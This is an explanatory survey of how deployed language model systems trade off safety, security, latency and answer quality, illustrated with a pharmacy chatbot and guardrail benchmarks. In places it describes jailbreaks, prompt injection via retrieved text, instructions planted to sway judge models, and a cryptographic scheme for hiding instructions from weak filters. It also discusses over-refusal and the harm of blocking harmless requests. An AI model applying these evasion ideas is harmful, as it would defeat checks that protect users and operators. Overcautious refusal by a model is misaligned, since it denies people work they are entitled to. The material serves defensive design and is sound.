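# Balancing safety, security, speed and answer quality in deployed large language model systems

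## Safety, security, speed and quality in an LLM product

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes an answer piece by piece in response to what a person types. Customers seldom use one on its own. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) uses the term "large language model system" for everything a company deploys: the model, its standing instructions, the documents it can look up, the software tools it can operate, the monitoring and the human operators. The company wants this system to harm nobody, withstand attacks, and answer quickly and well. These aims conflict because protective checks take time and computing power and sometimes block harmless requests.

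Safety, security, speed and answer quality all matter in a pharmacy's customer assistant. In September 2026 Loblaw, the Canadian retailer that owns the Shoppers Drug Mart chain, launched an assistant named PC Chat. According to The Canadian Press' *Loblaw's PC Health launches chatbot as more people turn to AI* (2026), PC Chat processed more than 100,000 questions in its first week, draws on more than 1,000 Canadian clinical sources, and can read a customer's pharmacy history if the customer links it. PC Health, the Loblaw service that hosts the assistant, also lets users book a pharmacist inside the chat.

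Suppose three people write to an assistant like this. A man in distress asks how many of his sleeping tablets would be fatal. Someone types in a neighbour's name and date of birth, hoping to see the neighbour's prescriptions. A customer with a new antibiotic asks whether it is safe to take with her blood pressure tablets.

The distressed man's message is a matter of safety, which means protecting users and third parties from harm done by or with the system's output. The snooper's message is a matter of security, which means resisting people who deliberately try to make the system break its rules, leak data or misuse its tools. The customer with the antibiotic needs a correct answer (quality) before she takes the tablet (speed). Speed is also much of the reason companies build these products. *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do* (Kayser, 2026) quotes an Amazon Web Services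 director who says that up to 60% of patients' calls are about routine matters such as bookings and refills, and that each involves a phone tree and a wait on hold. Amazon has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells a product to handle such calls, but the complaint is familiar to people who have phoned a clinic.

### The path of one request

The antibiotic question first reaches an input check, which is one kind of guardrail. A guardrail is any check outside the main model that screens inputs, outputs or actions. Many guardrails rely on a classifier, a model that scores text as allowed or disallowed and is usually smaller than the model it guards. An input check helps with safety when it detects the distressed man's message, and with security when it detects a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block. It can also keep an assistant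 on topic. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes such a check at Uber, where the assistant cannot start work until the classifier has approved the message.

The input check therefore delays every question and wrongly blocks some. When the Uber team compared classifiers, the fastest took a median of 81 milliseconds (ms) but approved only 49% to 67% of ordinary requests. The one they deployed took 95 ms and approved 99% to 100%. But it was less secure against a generic set of attacks, letting through 15% of them, compared with 11% for the fastest.

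Next the system retrieves documents, perhaps the antibiotic's official product information and the customer's own medication list. This is the best place to stop the snooper. Natanzi and Tang advise enforcing access rights before the search, so that records the user isn't allowed to see can't influence the results. *LLM guardrails*, a guide by Sobolik and George from the monitoring company Datadog, recommends tying the caller's identity and permissions to every request. If the neighbour's file never reaches the model, no prompt can extract it. Users have to log in, but this takes little computing and doesn't make the answer worse. Retrieval does give attackers a new route, prompt injection, in which they hide instructions in material the model reads to try to redirect it.

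The model then generates the answer. Its developer has usually trained it to refuse dangerous requests, which adds almost no delay because it requires no separate step. But this training reduces answer quality through over-refusal, in which the model itself refuses to help with a harmless request. For example, a model that refuses any request that mentions combining drugs would give the antibiotic customer no help.

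An output check scans the draft answer for dangerous advice, which serves safety, and for other people's data or internal secrets, which serves security. It can't check the whole answer until the model finishes writing it, so the customer looks at an empty screen until then. Many products instead stream the answer, showing it piece by piece as the model writes it, which complicates the check.

If the customer asks for a refill, the system makes a tool call, which is an instruction to other software. Systems often make several tool calls before the final reply. AP's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) describes a Utah program in which a chatbot refills prescriptions without a visit to the doctor's office. A wrong refill can be more dangerous than a wrong sentence because the customer may take the medicine without questioning it. The system therefore needs a check on actions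 as well as on output. Uber's output check inspects only the final response, so an unauthorised order could go through if the closing message looked harmless. Narrow permissions and fixed formats for tool calls improve both safety and security and add little delay. Natanzi and Tang recommend human approval for high-impact operations, which can mean waiting for a pharmacist.

PC Chat displays links to its sources, which lets a careful reader catch a mistake. After a block, the screen can show the distressed man a crisis number or a pharmacist's telephone line instead of a bare error message, so that he has someone to call. This adds no noticeable computation or delay.

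Afterwards the company reviews its logs. Uber's system records each decision, how long it took and which version of the rules was used. The team tests new rules in "shadow mode", applying them to a sample of live traffic without affecting any user, and a person must approve each new version before it takes effect. Log review can improve safety, security, speed and quality without delaying users, though it needs staff and computing. Keeping the logs also creates a privacy risk, because stored health conversations are worth stealing. Pal and colleagues describe sampling, redacting and eventually deleting the text they keep.

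### How companies measure the aims

| Measure | What it counts | Pharmacy example |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | Share of harmless requests or answers that a safeguard flags | The antibiotic question meets a block |
| False negative rate | Share of harmful requests or answers that a safeguard lets through | The input check passes the snooper's request |
| Attack success rate | Share of attack attempts that reach the attacker's goal | The snooper sees the neighbour's prescriptions |
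| Task success | Share of tasks the system completes correctly | The right refill goes to the right person |
| Time to first token | Wait between sending a request and seeing the first piece of the answer | The empty screen |
| Total time | Wait until the answer or action is complete | The full reply, or a confirmed booking |
| Slowest 1% (P99) | The delay that 99% of requests stay within | A wait long enough that the customer gives up |
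| Compute overhead | Extra computing spent on safeguards, as a share of what the main model uses | Servers that run the classifiers |

The two error rates have different denominators. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that are wrongly flagged, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful cases that are missed. Pal and colleagues report wrongly blocking under 1% and wrongly allowing under 2% in production. At a 1% false positive rate, a service that received 100,000 harmless questions a week would wrongly block 1,000 of them. Most classifiers produce a score, and the company chooses the threshold above which they flag a request. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also flags more harmless ones.

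An error rate also depends on what the tester counts as an error. Pal and colleagues built test messages that joined a legitimate request to an improper one, and their guardrail blocked 92.2% of them. The false positive rate was 3.6% when they labelled these messages as ones to block and 17.1% when they labelled them as ones to allow, although the guardrail's decisions were the same. The share of traffic that a guardrail blocks is an even less reliable measure of its accuracy, since a high share might reflect a wave of attacks or a badly written rule. To estimate real error rates, the Uber team has a stronger model judge samples of traffic. Reviewers then decide the cases where that model and the guardrail disagree, along with some where they agree.

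Attack success rate needs similar care. Natanzi and Tang point out that a jailbreak that yields unsafe text is not equivalent to an assistant that sends an unauthorised email. They also want every security test to measure usefulness, to expose defences that "simply break the system", such as refusing every request, which gives an attack success rate of zero.

Average delay does not show how slow the slowest requests are. In tests of *Reflex-Guard* (2026), a lightweight input filter, one version had a median delay of 41 ms and a 99th-percentile (P99) delay of 326 ms. Heavier traffic makes the slowest requests slower still. On a single processor, Uber's classifier kept its median between 19 and 25 ms as traffic rose from 5 to 50 requests a second, but its P99 rose from 77 to 104 ms. Those figures exclude network time. The chance of meeting a slow check also grows over a conversation. If slow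 checks occur independently, a conversation of ten messages with two checks each has about an 18% chance of including at least one from the slowest 1%.

### Computing cost and waiting time

A safeguard can use a lot of extra computing, which the company pays for, without making users wait longer. *Protect* (2025), a guardrail for business systems, returns its decision on text in a median of 65 ms, then writes its reasons to a log while the request proceeds. *LiSA* (2026), a method for adapting guardrails to reported mistakes, revises its rules offline. Uber's shadow mode also adds computing without delaying the user.

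An output check that takes little computing can still delay the first visible word by many seconds if it can't start until the answer is finished. Calling a remotely hosted model can also add delay. The Uber team tried commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic as guardrails and found that network and serving overhead kept them from reliably meeting a 100 ms limit, so it ran an open model on its own servers.

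A delay matters more when the task is short. *StepGuard* (2026), which checks an assistant's individual actions, needed about 0.6 seconds per check and 4.22 checks per task, or 2.53 seconds in all. That was 7.24% of the total time, which implies that tasks took about 35 seconds. A single 0.6-second check before a two-second chat reply would lengthen the wait by 30%. According to *COGNIT-Guard* (2026), designers of input checks for live chat typically aim for under 50 ms.

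Some engineering reduces both computing and delay. About 93% of the text that Uber's classifier reads is instructions and policy, which are the same for every request. The servers store the processed form of that text and reuse it, so the classifier can apply the same rules to each new message faster and with less computing.

### Why safety and security differ

Researchers disagree about where to draw the line between safety and security. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) separates them by intent, with safety covering unintended harm and security covering deliberate attack. It notes that the 2025 International AI Safety Report counts malicious use under safety. Many incidents involve both. If someone jailbreaks the pharmacy assistant to learn how to poison a relative, the jailbreak is a security failure, and the poisoning is a harm that safety work is meant to prevent.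 *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) places privacy under both, because data can leak through careless collection or theft.

Intent still matters because accidents and attacks require different defences. Lin and colleagues compare a checksum with cryptography. A checksum is a short number computed from a message to detect whether noise on the line has garbled the text. It doesn't protect against a forger, who can alter the message and compute a matching checksum. Protecting against forgery requires a code that depends on a secret key.

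Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, put the same difference in terms of probability. Accidents follow fairly stable patterns, so an engineer can estimate how often they happen and work on the average. Attackers look for the weakest point and return to it. A fault that ordinary use would trigger once in a million times is one that an attacker who finds it may trigger every time. In symbols, if L(θ, x) is the harm that a system with settings θ does on input x, safety work usually tries to solve

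min over θ of the average of L(θ, x) across ordinary inputs,

while security work tries to solve

min over θ of the maximum of L(θ, x) across every input an attacker could choose.

A filter can prevent many accidents but do badly against deliberate attacks. Qi and colleagues argue that it still deserves credit for the accidents it prevents, and this seems right so long as nobody advertises it as proof against attack. Safety and security are still linked, because a successful attack can switch off the safeguards that protect ordinary users, and a safety flaw, such as a model's tendency to treat whatever it reads as trustworthy, gives an attacker something to exploit.

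Improving one can also damage the other. Qi and colleagues cite work in which adversarial training, or training a model on attacks, made models more robust in the worst case but less accurate on ordinary inputs. In a deployed product, the conflict often arises from the subject matter of a request. The pharmacy's technician may paste in a suspicious log entry and ask how the attack works, and an intruder could ask the same question in the same words. Blocking the question hinders both, and the intruder may have other sources. Natanzi and Tang list log analysis, explaining malware and managing vulnerabilities among the legitimate uses of LLMs, and argue that the tools, credentials and exploit-writing workflows the system can reach matter most. The same difficulty arises in medicine. A parent whose toddler has swallowed some tablets needs to know the dangerous dose, which is almost what the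 distressed man asked.

### When a slow or useless system is unsafe

In a pharmacy, safety depends partly on speed and answer quality. Alfred (2026), in *A pharmacy chain in Vermont implemented AI for efficiency*, spoke to nearly a dozen customers of Kinney Drugs after the chain introduced an AI refill assistant. They described growing delays between when a doctor ordered a drug and when the pharmacy processed the order, and requests to refill the wrong drugs. One woman kept approving refills because she could not make out the drug's name on the phone, and accumulated four bottles of something she takes twice a week. These complaints do not give an error rate, and some of the delays may have had other causes. But late medicine and surplus medicine are both dangerous, and both can occur without an attack or a prohibited output from the model.

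Security specialists have long treated timely service as part of availability, the assurance that authorised users can use a system on demand. Availability is one of their three classic aims, alongside confidentiality and integrity. Qi and colleagues describe attackers who flood a model with dummy requests or craft inputs that take as long as possible to process. An elaborate guardrail that fails under the same load would help those attackers make the system unavailable. A person in crisis goes without an answer whether the cause is an attack, an overloaded classifier or an overcautious rule.

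People who get no useful answer can also go elsewhere. The Canadian Press cites a survey for the Canadian Medical Association in which about half of Canadians used AI tools to diagnose or treat their health problems, while only 27% trusted the tools to give accurate health information. Some people evidently use these tools without trusting them. If the pharmacy's assistant refuses to answer the antibiotic customer, she may ask a general chatbot that has no access to her medication list, or a product with no safeguards at all. The survey did not measure how often a refusal sends people to a riskier source, and a false positive rate doesn't measure this either, because it doesn't track what people do after they are blocked.

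## What theory says about when the aims conflict

A company has to choose between errors whenever its classifier scores some harmless messages higher than some harmful ones. Suppose the pharmacy's input check gives a score of 0.7 to the distressed man's question about sleeping tablets and 0.8 to a question from a parent whose toddler has swallowed the same tablets. A threshold of 0.6 flags both messages, and a threshold of 0.9 flags neither. A threshold of 0.75 flags only the parent's, which gets both messages wrong. No threshold stops the man's question and lets the parent's through, so the company must choose which mistake to accept or find a better way to tell the messages apart.

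### The trade-off curve

Provost and Fawcett's *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* describes the usual way to plot this choice. The horizontal axis shows the false positive rate, and the vertical axis shows the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches, which is one minus the false negative rate. Each threshold gives one point, and moving the threshold from one extreme to the other traces the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A classifier that flags nothing sits in the bottom left corner, one that flags everything sits in the top right, and a perfect one sits in the top left.

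Changing the threshold moves the company along the curve, so catching more harm generally means more false positives. Changing the classifier, or the design of the system around it, can produce a different curve. If the new curve is higher than the old one everywhere, the company can catch more harm at the same false positive rate, block fewer harmless requests while catching as much harm as before, or do some of both. The better classifier may still be slower or more expensive to run, in which case the company gives up some speed or uses more computing to get the improvement.

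Often neither of two classifiers is better on both axes, and the choice then depends on how bad each error is. Provost and Fawcett give the expected cost per request as

π × (1 − TP) × H + (1 − π) × FP × B,

where π is the share of requests that are harmful, TP is the share of those that the classifier catches, FP is the false positive rate, H is the cost of a missed harm and B is the cost of a wrong block.

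Uber's comparison of classifiers is one such case. The fastest classifier stopped 4 more attacks in every 100 than the one Uber deployed, but wrongly blocked 32 to 51 more ordinary requests in every 100. If one request in 1,000 were an attack, the fastest classifier would be the better choice under the formula only if a missed attack did at least 8,000 times as much harm as a wrong block, and perhaps nearly 13,000 times as much. Wrongly blocking a third of ordinary requests might also drive away most of a product's users.

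H and B are hard to agree on, but a team can rule out some classifiers without settling their values. Provost and Fawcett draw the tightest convex boundary around all the available curves. A classifier whose curve never touches that boundary is never the best choice, however the errors are weighted and however common the harm is.

Combining several checks can improve the trade-off between missed harms and wrong blocks. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, inserted instructions into text to sway the models judging it. Attacks on a small model, Gemma-3-4B, succeeded up to 73.8% of the time. When seven different models voted, the figure fell to 19.3%. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority is more accurate than its individual members if they err independently and each is right more than half the time. If seven judges each err independently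 on 20% of cases, the majority errs on about 3%, which would reduce both missed harms and wrong blocks. But if an attack fools each judge 60% of the time, again independently, it fools the majority 71% of the time. Gemma-3-4B did not meet the theorem's accuracy condition, and Maloyan attributes the improvement to the variety of models on the committee. Seven models of similar size also need about seven times the computing of one, although they can run in parallel, so the wait need not grow sevenfold.

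Other designs avoid the curve because they don't score anything, so they have no threshold to set wrongly. When the pharmacy's system enforces access rights before it searches, the snooper can't reach the neighbour's file, however innocent the request sounds.

### Where to set the threshold

Let p be the probability that a particular request is harmful. Answering it has an expected cost of p × H, because the company pays H if the request turns out to be harmful. Blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × B. Blocking is cheaper when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × B, which rearranges to

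p > B / (B + H).

If a missed harm is 10,000 times as bad as a wrong block, the company should block whenever the probability of harm exceeds 1/10,001, or about 0.01%, even if the request is 99.9% likely to be harmless. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) gives the more familiar example of a bank, which can rationally refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

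A milder response to a flag lowers B. For example, the company can use fallback, which sends a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. If this lowers B to 0.2, the threshold drops to 0.2/10,000.2, or about 0.002%, and the company should flag requests that are a fifth as likely to be harmful. However, the weaker model may also do some harm. If its answers to harmful requests did 10% as much damage as the main model's, fallback would be the best response when the probability of harm is between about 0.002% and 0.08%, and refusal would be better above that. If they did 80% as much damage, there would be no reason to lower the threshold.

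H and B must be measured from the same starting point. Elkan criticises the cost table in a well-known German credit dataset, which assigns the bank a cost of 1 for refusing a good borrower and 0 for refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash position is the same either way. A chatbot operator would make the equivalent mistake by counting in H all the harm a dangerous answer could do, rather than only the harm that blocking it prevents. If half of the people blocked would get the same answer elsewhere, H falls from 10,000 to 5,000 and the threshold doubles.

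H also differs between requests. For a wrong answer about a shop's opening hours, H might be 5, which would put the threshold at about 17%. A single threshold for every subject therefore blocks too many trivial requests or too few dangerous ones.

The formula requires the true probability that a request is harmful, and a classifier's score may be far from that probability. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, then deploys it where one request in 10,000 is harmful. Elkan derives a correction for this change in the base rate (the share of cases that are harmful). After correction, a score of 99% on the balanced examples means a true probability of only about 1%. The 0.01% threshold corresponds to a score of about 50%, and the 0.002% threshold to about 17%, so thresholds that sound very low are ordinary settings on the classifier's own scale.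 The correction assumes that harmful requests look the same in deployment as they did in training, but attackers have a strong incentive to make them look different.

### Rare harms and long tasks

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. The table compares two false positive rates for a classifier that screens one million requests, 100 of them harmful, and catches 95 of those 100. Precision is the share of flagged requests that are harmful. The last row assumes that each step of a task has the same independent chance of being wrongly flagged.

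| | 0.05% false positives | 0.38% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 95 | 95 |
| Harmless requests flagged | About 500 | About 3,800 |
| Precision | 16% | 2.4% |
| Wrong flags per harmful request caught | About 5 | 40 |
| Harmless 100-step tasks interrupted | About 5% | About 32% |

Overall accuracy is a poor measure when one class is rare. Provost and Fawcett warn that where one class outnumbers the other by 999 to 1, a rule that always picks the common class is 99.9% accurate. In the example above, flagging nothing would be 99.99% accurate. The classifier with the lower false positive rate stops 95% of the harm, but it makes 505 mistakes and is therefore only 99.95% accurate.

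A threshold can be right even when precision is low. With H at 10,000 and B at 1, the total loss without a classifier is 1,000,000. With the classifier, it is 50,500 at the lower false positive rate and 53,800 at the higher one, and 50,000 of each total comes from the five harmful requests it misses. If accepting the higher rate let the classifier catch one more of them, the total would fall to 43,800. This depends on H, though. At a 0.38% false positive rate, the classifier does more damage than it prevents if a missed harmful request is less than 40 times as bad as a wrong block.

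Precision matters more for what the company does after a flag. At 2.4% precision, suspending every flagged account would punish 40 harmless customers for each harmful one, and B would no longer be 1. Wrong flags also tend to be concentrated on particular groups. If the 500 in the example all went to pharmacists, nurses and security staff who together sent 10,000 of the million requests, their false positive rate would be 5%, a hundred times the average.

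Wrong flags also accumulate over a long task. An assistant that acts for a user may take 100 steps, and if each has a 0.05% chance of a wrong flag, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. To interrupt only 1% of such tasks, the rate per step would have to be about 0.01%. These figures assume that the steps are independent, but the steps in a real task share a subject. If the wrong flags cluster in a few tasks, fewer users lose their work, but a user whose project resembles something forbidden may be unable to finish it. Stopping a 100-step task at step 90 also wastes far more work than refusing a single question, so B grows as the task proceeds.

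### Behaviour that training makes rare

Researchers have also proved that certain defences cannot be perfect. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, examined bad behaviour that training reduces but does not remove. They treat the model's output as a mixture of two sources of text,

P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊,

where P₋ is ill-behaved, P₊ is well-behaved, and α is the weight of the ill-behaved source before anyone has typed a prompt. Safety training makes α very small.

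A prompt changes the weights, because the model continues a text in the manner of whichever source was more likely to have produced it. Each sentence typical of the ill-behaved source multiplies the odds in that source's favour by a factor of roughly e^β, where β measures how different the two sources are. Repeated multiplication soon overcomes a small starting value. Wolf and colleagues prove that a prompt exists that brings the model's behaviour within ε of the ill-behaved source's, and that it needs only

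(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences. For the LLaMA family of models, they estimate that ln(1/α) lies between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. Even at the lowest of those values for β, making the behaviour a million times rarer would lengthen the attack by fewer than three sentences.

The same logarithm limits how much protection a company can gain from extra computing. One defence is to generate n answers and show the user the best-behaved one, which adds (ln n)/β sentences to the bound on the attack's length. Generating 100 answers would take 100 times as much computing as generating one, but the attacker would need less than one more sentence. Standing instructions to behave well do better, since the attack must grow in proportion to their length. Refusals during a conversation also help, because the model's own well-behaved replies become part of its input along with the attacker's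 text.

Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on a chat model, Llama 2 13B. They could not extract a source of bad behaviour from it, so they trained a copy to behave badly and used the copy's sentences as the prompt. The original model began to misbehave after about three sentences, close to the predicted number, and a standing instruction delayed this by about one sentence. β was also about five times higher in the safety-trained model than in the untrained one. They conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out.

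The proof assumes that the two sources remain distinguishable however long the prompt becomes, that no prompt makes the ill-behaved source behave well, and that nothing adjusts the model while it runs. Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length could in theory serve as a guardrail, but this is little use for a pharmacy assistant that has to read several pages of product information. More importantly, the theorem covers a model without an input check. The proof assumes that the attacking sentences differ statistically from well-behaved text, so a separate classifier has something to detect. The result is therefore a good argument against relying on training alone but a weak one against layered systems.

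*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) characterises a different limit on training, the best result that any training method can achieve from a given base model and measure of good behaviour. A developer who knew this limit could tell whether to keep improving the training or put the effort elsewhere.

### Filters that are weaker than the model

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models, no separate input filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof relies on a time-lock puzzle, a cryptographic device that is quick to create and slow to solve.

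The attacker multiplies two large prime numbers to get n, picks a number r, and sets the puzzle of squaring r, t times in succession, keeping only the remainder after division by n:

solution = r^(2^t) mod n.

Cryptographers believe that anyone who doesn't know the primes must do the squarings one after another, so extra processors don't help. The attacker, who knows the primes, takes a shortcut to the solution and uses it as the key to encrypt a harmful instruction. The result looks like a string of random digits. A text generator normally makes random choices as it writes. If it uses these digits instead, it produces an ordinary-looking message with the instruction hidden inside. The model in the proof recovers the digits from the message, does the t squarings to get the key, decrypts the instruction and follows it. A filter without time for the squarings can't detect the instruction.

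Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for output filters, which holds even when the filter uses more computing power than the model. It concerns harm that the filter can't detect from the text and that only appears when someone acts on the answer. Their example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering the company away from certain kinds of client. The theorem has little bearing on a plainly worded recipe for poison, which an output filter can recognise.

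The input result depends on time-lock puzzles being as hard as cryptographers believe, on a large supply of varied innocent prompts, and on a filter that has no access to the model's internals. It also depends on a model built to unlock hidden instructions, which Ball and colleagues concede may behave in a contrived way. But they argue that contrived weaknesses have become real before, citing a 2016 theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts through a flaw that had looked like a theoretical edge case.

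*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), a later version of their paper, adds experiments. Many known jailbreaks passed two small public filters, and usually more got through when they were disguised so that the model had to do some work to recover them. These tests support the general worry about weak filters, but they don't reproduce the theorem, in which hidden messages look exactly like ordinary ones. Text in a simple disguise looks odd, so a company could block it, though this would also block some harmless messages from programmers and puzzle fans.

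### How far the proofs bind a real product

Ball and colleagues' theorem should be applied with caution because it requires only a single model on which filtering fails. They justify this by imagining an outside body that must filter any company's model without seeing inside it. A company that guards its own model has an easier task, since its filter has to work only for that model. The theorem also applies only to filters whose running time stays below t^ε, where t is the model's running time and ε is some number between 0 and 1. A guard that always used a constant fraction of the model's computing, such as a hundredth, would exceed that limit for large t. Such a guard might still fail, but the theorem doesn't prove that it must.

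A check can also reuse the model's own computation. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) points out that a separate guard needs its own pass over the text and has no access to what happens inside the model. An activation probe, a very small classifier that reads the main model's internal numbers, adds little computing but draws on all the work the model has already done. If the model has solved the puzzle and decrypted the instruction, those numbers should contain some trace of the instruction. The theorem's assumptions don't cover this case, but that doesn't prove that probes work, because a probe can miss a trace it has not learned to recognise. Ball and colleagues conclude that filtering requires both access to the model's internals and computing comparable to the model's own. With a probe, a company may not have to do that computing twice.

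The input theorem exposes a weakness in a cascade, in which a check that uses little compute screens all traffic and passes suspicious cases to a stronger check that uses more. The first check is the kind of weak filter that the proof describes. A well-hidden instruction would never look suspicious enough to reach the stronger check, so the cascade can save compute without missing such attacks only if the first check relies on a signal that attackers can't easily disguise.

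In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) looked for a limit in practice by wrapping a range of current models in simple filters and giving the filters more and more attempts to find a safe answer. The rate of harmful output fell, then levelled off above zero for every model and every type of filter. However, they identified harm mainly by keywords, so some of the remaining output counted as harmful could be harmless text containing an alarming word, and stronger filters might level off lower. The experiment is better evidence of diminishing returns than of a minimum rate of harm that every product must have.

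Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, state most precisely what is impossible. For a model that could produce any finite text, a guard with no false positives or false negatives is possible if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always determine whether an output breaks it. A list of banned phrases is decidable, but a ban on programs that would do something harmful when run is not, so every guard for that ban makes infinitely many mistakes. Those mistakes can still be rare in practice. Amer and colleagues prove that for any target rate above zero, there is a guard that blocks all forbidden outputs and wrongly blocks permitted ones less often than the target, though their proof doesn't provide a general method for building it. The impossibility theorem also doesn't apply to real products that limit the length of their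 answers.

A monitor can perfectly enforce some rules about actions. For example, if it sees every refill order and can stop it, it can enforce "place no refill order without a pharmacist's approval" without estimating the customer's intentions. It can't guarantee the same for actions that are harmful because of their content. A rule against emailing misleading medical advice still requires something to judge each email. Perfect enforcement also doesn't make a rule good, since a customer who needs tablets on a Sunday may have to wait until Monday for approval.

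An imperfect defence can also succeed if it makes attacks too expensive. Amer and colleagues show that the expected loss per use is at least the share of uses by attackers, multiplied by their chance of success and the loss from each success. With the earlier figures, 0.01% × 5% × 10,000 gives 0.05 per request, or 50,000 per million, which equals the loss from the five missed requests. The company can reduce this loss by catching more attacks or giving people less reason to try.

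Suppose a successful attack is worth V to the attacker and each attempt costs c. If the guard misses 5% of attempts, success takes 20 attempts on average, so attacking is worthwhile only when c is less than V/20. When attempts are free and independent, the guard offers little protection, because 100 attempts have a more than 99% chance of at least one success. Suspending accounts after repeated flags and requiring a verified identity to open a new one both raise c. They also make false positives more harmful to honest users, so they suit a high-precision classifier far better than one that raises 40 false flags for every correct one.

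This calculation changes once an attacker finds a prompt that works every time. The search may be expensive, but the attacker can then reuse or publish the prompt, and each further use costs almost nothing. If finding the prompt costs D and it works k times before the company blocks it, the search is worthwhile whenever k × V exceeds D. A company that notices and fixes a working jailbreak within hours keeps k small, which can deter an attacker even though the filter has failed. The impossibility proofs don't rule out this kind of deterrence, but they don't supply values for V, c or D. A determined attacker who wants one catastrophic success may be willing to spend almost any amount.

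## Benchmarks of guardrail accuracy, false alarms and delay

To choose a guardrail with the cost formulas above, a company needs each candidate's error rates and delay. Benchmarks estimate these by running several guardrails on the same harmful and harmless prompts and counting the mistakes.

### The kinds of guardrail

A keyword rule looks for listed words or patterns. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey and test of guardrails against jailbreaks, describes one that finds phone numbers and email addresses by their format. Keyword rules need almost no computing, and anyone can see why one flagged a message, but rewording a message defeats them. In the pharmacy, a rule against the phrase "fatal dose" would block a nurse who used those words and miss the distressed man, who asked how many tablets would be fatal.

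A small text classifier learns from labelled examples. Meta's Prompt Guard has 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), roughly a hundredth as many as a typical LLM trained for moderation. It can detect rewordings that resemble its training examples, but it makes only limited use of context.

Hosted moderation services from companies such as OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon return a risk score for any text a customer sends. The provider runs the classifier, and the customer can't inspect it.

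A general LLM can also act as a judge. The company gives it a written policy and asks whether a message violates that policy. The company can then change the policy just by editing the instructions, but a large model takes longer to decide.

Guard models are LLMs trained specifically for moderation. Llama Guard, also from Meta, writes only a short verdict, while GuardReasoner writes out its reasons first. Writing the reasons takes longer because an LLM produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

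Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, compared six general LLMs with four guard models on the same items, about half of them harmful. The general models wrongly flagged 33% of the harmless items on average, and all four guard models flagged fewer. But Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, partly because ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm. The general models also differed greatly, so a buyer learns little from the type of guardrail alone. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of harmless items and missed 8% of harmful ones, while OLMo 2 7B flagged 10% and missed 54%.

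All six general models were also overconfident, which matters because the threshold formula requires true probabilities. One numerical correction per model cut the error in their stated probabilities by a factor of 2.8 to 6 without changing any decision. Human review of the least confident decisions can reduce the number of wrong ones. When Hu set aside the half of the items on which Gemma 2 9B was least confident, its error rate fell from 17.3% on all items to 8.4% on the rest. OLMo's fell only from 32% to 25%, because its confidence predicted its mistakes less well. Reviewing half of all traffic would be far too slow and expensive for a chatbot, so a company could send only a small share of messages to review.

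### The "no free lunch" study

Kuamr, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, define three costs of a guardrail. If y is the model's answer and y′ is what remains after the guardrail has acted, the costs are

residual risk = P(guardrail accepts y′, given that y′ is harmful),

lost utility = average of U(y) − U(y′),

usability loss = P(guardrail rejects y′, given that y′ is safe), together with the average added delay.

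U is a score for how useful an answer is for the task. Residual risk is the false negative rate, and the probability in the usability loss is the false positive rate. The "no free lunch" hypothesis is that reducing residual risk necessarily increases lost utility or usability loss.

To test it, the team assembled five collections of attacks. Three already existed: SAGE, WildJailbreak and a set of prompt injections. The team added one of long prompts with the attack deep in the text, and one of "advanced" jailbreaks that had already beaten leading models. The team used another five collections to measure how it handled legitimate requests. PHTest contains harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, a second set adapted from the company Guardrails AI is similar, and the other three contain ordinary requests.

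The team tested 22 setups on these collections: five open-source guardrails, five hosted services, and four general LLMs, each run with three sets of instructions. The simple set listed ten prohibited categories, the detailed set added definitions and examples, and the last set required the model to reason through four steps before deciding.

The results are F1 scores, which combine precision with the share of harmful prompts caught and run from 0 to 1. The study uses a weighted version that also gives credit for passing harmless prompts. When every prompt in a collection is harmless, as in PHTest, this version makes false alarms look rarer than they are. For example, the small classifier iad-v3 scored 0.819 on PHTest, which would mean it blocked about 31% of the prompts.

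| Guardrail | PHTest (harmless) | WildJailbreak (attacks) | Delay on attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| iad-v3, small classifier | 0.819 | 0.857 | 0.04 s |
| Enkrypt AI, hosted | 0.920 | 0.843 | 0.05 s |
| Microsoft Azure, hosted | 1.000 | 0.162 | 0.07 s |
| Amazon Bedrock, hosted | 0.938 | 0.785 | 0.20 s |
| OpenAI moderation, hosted | 0.896 | 0.608 | 0.28 s |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, detailed | 0.957 | 0.862 | 0.59 s |
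| GPT-4o, simple | 0.975 | 0.819 | 1.04 s |
| GPT-4o, detailed | 0.962 | 0.909 | 1.47 s |
| GPT-4o, reasoning | 0.956 | 0.897 | 4.82 s |
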